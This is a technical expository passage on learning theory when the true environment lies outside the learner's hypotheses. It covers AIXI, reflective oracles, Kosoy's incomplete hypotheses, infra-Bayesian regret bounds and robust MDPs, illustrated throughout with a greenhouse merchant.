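If the merchant's greenhouse follows any computable law, some program on the list describes it exactly, so realizability is a very weak assumption. Learning can still take a lot of data. A one-kilobyte program has about 8,000 bits, which allows an extra loss averaging 2.2 bits a day over ten years of daily records, more than the total loss of 1 bit a day for a forecaster that always gives probability one half.

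Nobody can compute the mixture, either. If a program could, a second program could run it and, like the adversary that defeats any forecaster, produce a sequence on which the mixture loses at least 1 bit a day. The mixture's total loss would then be infinite, which is a contradiction because its loss on any computable sequence is finite. Restricting the list to fast programs is only a limited fix. If the merchant includes every program that takes at most a second per forecast, running them all takes far more than a second, so the merchant's own method is not on the list.

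Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's mixture to agents that act. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, under some assumptions, but is itself uncomputable, so it has to be outside the environments it reasons about. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot store even one exact model of the whole. *Embedded Agency* concludes that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, so a number of theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

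### When the environment contains other learners

Even a small environment can be too complex for a learner to model if it contains another learner of the same kind. Suppose two merchants choose each morning between the market square and the harbour. The first wants to be where the second is, and the second wants to avoid the first. Each has a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best response.

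If each merchant's prior gives positive probability to what the other actually does, their forecasts of each other become accurate, by the theorem on merging opinions. But each merchant's strategy is a best response to a mixture of strategies, and may be more complicated than any strategy in that mixture. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the *grain of truth* problem, which is to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that several natural versions of the problem have no solution.

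*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gets around the difficulty with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that query the oracle. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

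With access to such an oracle, an agent can be Bayes-optimal for a class of environments and still be part of an environment in that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) acknowledges that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. Its class contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Players who don't know the game still converge if they use Thompson sampling.

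The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a computer can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answer but can never determine how close the current one is. So the result shows that learners of equal power can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't give the merchants a usable method.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

In the forum comment where she described the agnostic theory as thin, Kosoy also proposed dropping the requirement that a hypothesis describe the environment completely. An *incomplete hypothesis* states some constraints on the environment and leaves the rest open. She called the setting quasi-realizable because some hypotheses in the class must be true, but none has to be complete.

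Her example is a bandit problem with an action for every number from 0 to 1. For the merchant, the action could be the share of peat in a potting mix, and the reward $r(x)$ the yield from share $x$, also between 0 and 1. Repeating a trial gives the same yield. She compared three versions:

- **Realizable.** The yield is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $d$. Any $d+1$ trials determine the whole curve, so for a quadratic the merchant needs three.
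- **Agnostic.** The yield can be any function, and the merchant still has to find the best mix. This is hopeless, since trials say nothing about untested mixes, and one of those might be far better.
- **Quasi-realizable.** The yield can again be any function. Each hypothesis says only that the yield is never below a certain polynomial of degree at most $d$ with values between 0 and 1. The merchant has to do as well as the highest point of any correct lower bound.

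For the third version, Kosoy suggested an optimistic rule. The learner takes the polynomials that no trial has contradicted, picks the one with the highest peak, tests the mix at that peak, and repeats. She had not derived a convergence rate, but thought convergence would probably be fast for small $d$.

A crude rate is easy to prove when there is no noise. Suppose two trials, at $x_s$ and later at $x_t$, both fall short of the target by more than $\varepsilon$. The polynomial that suggested the later trial reaches at least the target at $x_t$, because every correct lower bound was still available. At $x_s$ it is no higher than the yield observed there, so it is more than $\varepsilon$ higher at $x_t$ than at $x_s$. Markov's inequality for polynomials limits its slope to $d^2$, so the points are more than $\varepsilon/d^2$ apart. Fewer than $1+d^2/\varepsilon$ trials can therefore fall short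 by more than $\varepsilon$. For quadratics and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is at most 400 trials, however irregular the yield is.

However, the target may be low. If one secret mix yields 0.9 and all the others yield 0.3, no correct polynomial bound rises above 0.3, so the merchant succeeds by achieving 0.3. The agnostic version was impossible because it required finding the secret mix, and the new goal doesn't.

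### Predicting what a hypothesis allows

A learner can also forecast with incomplete hypotheses. Suppose that in the merchant's records, each even-numbered day's result repeats the previous day's, while the odd days follow no known rule. A full probability model would have to describe the odd days too. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents the even-day rule as the convex set of all processes that obey it. Given a countable list of such sets, the paper's method produces forecasts that converge to every set on the list that contains the true process.

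The convergence is in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which measures how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This is a weaker requirement than convergence in total variation, where a forecast for an infinite sequence of coin flips is at the maximum distance from the truth even if it gets the coin's bias only slightly wrong.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the same idea for mistake bounds, with sets of outcomes instead of sets of distributions. A hypothesis gives the set of outcomes that can follow each input, and the learner also predicts a set. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and no outcome that the true hypothesis rules out.

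Learning can be much slower under this rule. Suppose the merchant has 1000 varieties of seed, one of which always germinates, while the others may or may not. Predicting "either" for the one that always germinates is a mistake, but the merchant can't tell this from the outcome. An adversary can therefore ask about one variety until the merchant risks saying "certain to germinate", then let that seed fail and move on to the next. This forces 999 mistakes within a million rounds, whereas halving makes at most 9 when one of 1000 ordinary rules is right.

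Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class, the best possible number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is either constant, of order $\sqrt N$, or of order $N$, up to logarithmic factors. The $\sqrt N$ case doesn't occur in ordinary online learning with a true hypothesis. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a related setting, in which the learner names a single outcome and the true hypothesis may allow several.

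### Worst-case value

An agent also needs a way to choose when its hypotheses don't determine the probabilities. One option is to rate each action by its lowest expected value across the distributions a hypothesis allows. Economists and philosophers call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the long history of modelling it with sets of distributions. For example, people will usually pay less to bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black than from one with 50 of each, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because at least one colour would have a probability of 0.5 or more. But someone who allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, and rates bets by their lowest expected value, would value a $100 bet on either colour at $40, compared with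 $50 for the urn with 50 of each.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning on this rule, which they called infra-Bayesianism. They presented it in 2020, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In the notation of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. The guaranteed value of the action is

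$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\,r(a,o),$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $r$ the reward. The hypothesis is true if the distribution of outcomes always lies in the set for the chosen action. Within the set, the environment may choose differently every round, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done. The regret against a true $M$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(M)=T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t),$$

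taken for the worst environment that fits $M$. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the best of their guarantees.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a town with one road to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. Each crossing has a traffic light. The average number of leisure trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Suppose each light has a one-minute cycle and that trips, counted in thousands, average 0.6 for leisure and 0.3 on the third road. Kosoy's formula for the total waiting time then gives the following.

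| Red light for leisure drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on both roads | 9 | 9 |
| 20 seconds on the beach road, 40 on the cinema road | 7 | 13 |

The equal setting guarantees a total wait of at most 9, and no other setting guarantees less. The town has to learn the two averages, but it doesn't need to know why people prefer the beach.

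### Updating without changing the plan

Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating a single distribution. Suppose half of all mornings are cold, and the merchant has two models but no probabilities for which one is right.

| Reward | Warm morning | Cold morning, heat | Cold morning, don't heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Before dawn, a plan not to heat on a cold morning is worth 0.4 under Model 1 and 0.6 under Model 2, so it guarantees 0.4. A plan to heat guarantees only 0.25. If the morning is cold and the merchant updates each model by Bayes' rule alone, heating now guarantees 0.5 and not heating only 0.2, so the merchant would abandon the better plan and heat.

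The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by giving each model a weight and an offset, which records the rewards in the cases that did not happen. On a cold morning both models have weight 0.5. The offset is 0 for Model 1 and 0.5 for Model 2, which would have given a reward of 1 on a warm morning. Not heating is then worth at least $\min(0.4,\,0.5+0.1)=0.4$ and heating at least 0.25, the same values as before dawn. When there is only one distribution, the offset makes no difference to the choice, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

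### Regret bounds for bandits

The 2024 thesis contains an algorithm for bandits with incomplete hypotheses, called IUCB. It is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic in choosing between them:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, take the one with the highest guaranteed value, and choose the action that achieves it.
2. Repeat that action until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set of remaining hypotheses substantially.
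3. Discard the hypotheses that the average outcome contradicts, and start again.

If the action pays at least what the hypothesis guarantees, there is no regret. If it keeps paying less, the average outcome must lie outside the set that the hypothesis allows, which is evidence against it. Kosoy proves that the regret over $N$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C,$$

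ignoring logarithms. Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ the number of linear constraints in each, and $C$ the range of the rewards. The other two describe the geometry. $S$ is small if the constraints only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, and $R$ depends on how the constraints are scaled. If the hypotheses are separated by a suitable gap, the regret grows only like $\ln N$.

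The bound does not depend on the number of actions, so it covers the traffic lights, which have infinitely many settings. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply here, because the results of one setting don't come from a fixed distribution and a small change in a light could abruptly change where people drive.

This theorem requires each constraint to be an equation, such as "leisure trips average 0.6". The polynomial example used inequalities, and Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The thesis proves a lower bound for a related family whose actions are the points of a sphere in $D$ dimensions and whose constraints come close to being inequalities. In the limiting case, the regret is at least of order $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, or $N^{0.9}$ for $D=21$. This is consistent with the fast rate for potting mixes, where there is no noise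 and the actions lie on a line. The number of well-separated points to test grows exponentially with the dimension.

### From bandits to episodes

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including episodic reinforcement learning. Their algorithm forecasts the outcome of every action, then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that keep regret low under every hypothesis that roughly fits the forecasts. For now, it can ignore any hypothesis that doesn't fit, because the next outcomes will show whether the hypothesis or the forecast is wrong. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the best such choice can do. If this coefficient falls like a power of the permitted mismatch, and good forecasts are possible, regret grows like $T$ raised to a power below 1. If it falls more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

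The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts stray from it. One further bettor makes money if the forecasts of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that no outcome changes the bettors' total wealth. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible, so neither error can continue for long. With 1000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, the total squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts and any true hypothesis is at most $\ln(40{,}000)$, or about 10.6, over any number of rounds.

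For reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are *robust MDPs*, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions for the reward and next state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

again ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. For 30-day seasons with ten temperature bands and two actions, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 180 million seasons, if we ignore constants. That is a lot, but doubling the length of the season only multiplies it by four.

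The temperature bands don't need to form a true MDP. The class contains every robust MDP on the chosen states, subject only to a limit on total reward, and the environment's behavior within the sets may depend on the whole history. So every greenhouse fits some member of the class, even if only the one that rules nothing out. In this sense the theorem assumes almost nothing about the environment, and Kosoy found this kind of result missing from the theory of reinforcement learning.

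The combination lock shows what the learner gives up in return. Following the secret schedule raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, but a hypothesis based only on the date has to allow for a mistake earlier in the season, so no true hypothesis guarantees more than 0.5. Every policy achieves that immediately, so the learner doesn't have to find the schedule. If the merchant could see each evening whether the schedule had been right so far, a true hypothesis would guarantee 0.6, and the learner would have to find it. Appel and Kosoy point out that regret against the best action in hindsight can be exponential in the horizon for robust MDPs, a problem their weaker standard avoids.

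The proof replaces each robust MDP with a simpler one that guarantees at least as much. For every day and state, the simpler MDP has one recommended action and guarantees only that this action's expected reward plus a score for the next state is at least a certain number. It doesn't constrain the other actions. So inequalities are enough here, as they were for the potting mixes.

### What pessimism costs

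In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured its advantages and disadvantages compared with Bayesian agents. In their main experiment, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the action with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of losing 1000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, which may be badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

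| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

These figures measure regret against an agent who knows the true world. In a safe world, each choice of the worse action adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times. The agent avoids the better action because it might be a trap, so it never learns that the action is safe. Its regret against the informed agent therefore grows linearly. The $\sqrt T$ theorems don't rule this out, because they bound regret against the guaranteed value.

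How pessimistic the agent is depends on how its designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses. Here a single hypothesis covered both safe and risky worlds. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, an agent with low regret against it would have to try the action with the higher reward and accept the resulting losses in risky worlds. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which uncertainties the agent should resolve by trying things and which it should only guard against. A Bayesian designer has to choose a prior instead, and the third row of the table shows how bad the result can be.

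The class must also contain a hypothesis that is both true and useful. If the merchant's only hypothesis is that at least 80% of seeds germinate every month, and one month the rate is 79%, the theorems give no guarantee. Adding the hypothesis "at least 75%" restores a guarantee, but a lower one. Appel and Kosoy also widen hypotheses slightly so that they can replace an infinite class with a finite list. Widening handles small errors, but someone still has to think of constraints that are nearly true and strong enough to be useful.

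Incomplete hypotheses don't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

Computation is a further obstacle. The thesis does not address running time, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ for robust MDPs when the agent cannot observe the environment's choices directly. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that runs quickly because it stores only the corners of each set of distributions, but it handles only stateless problems with a few hypotheses.
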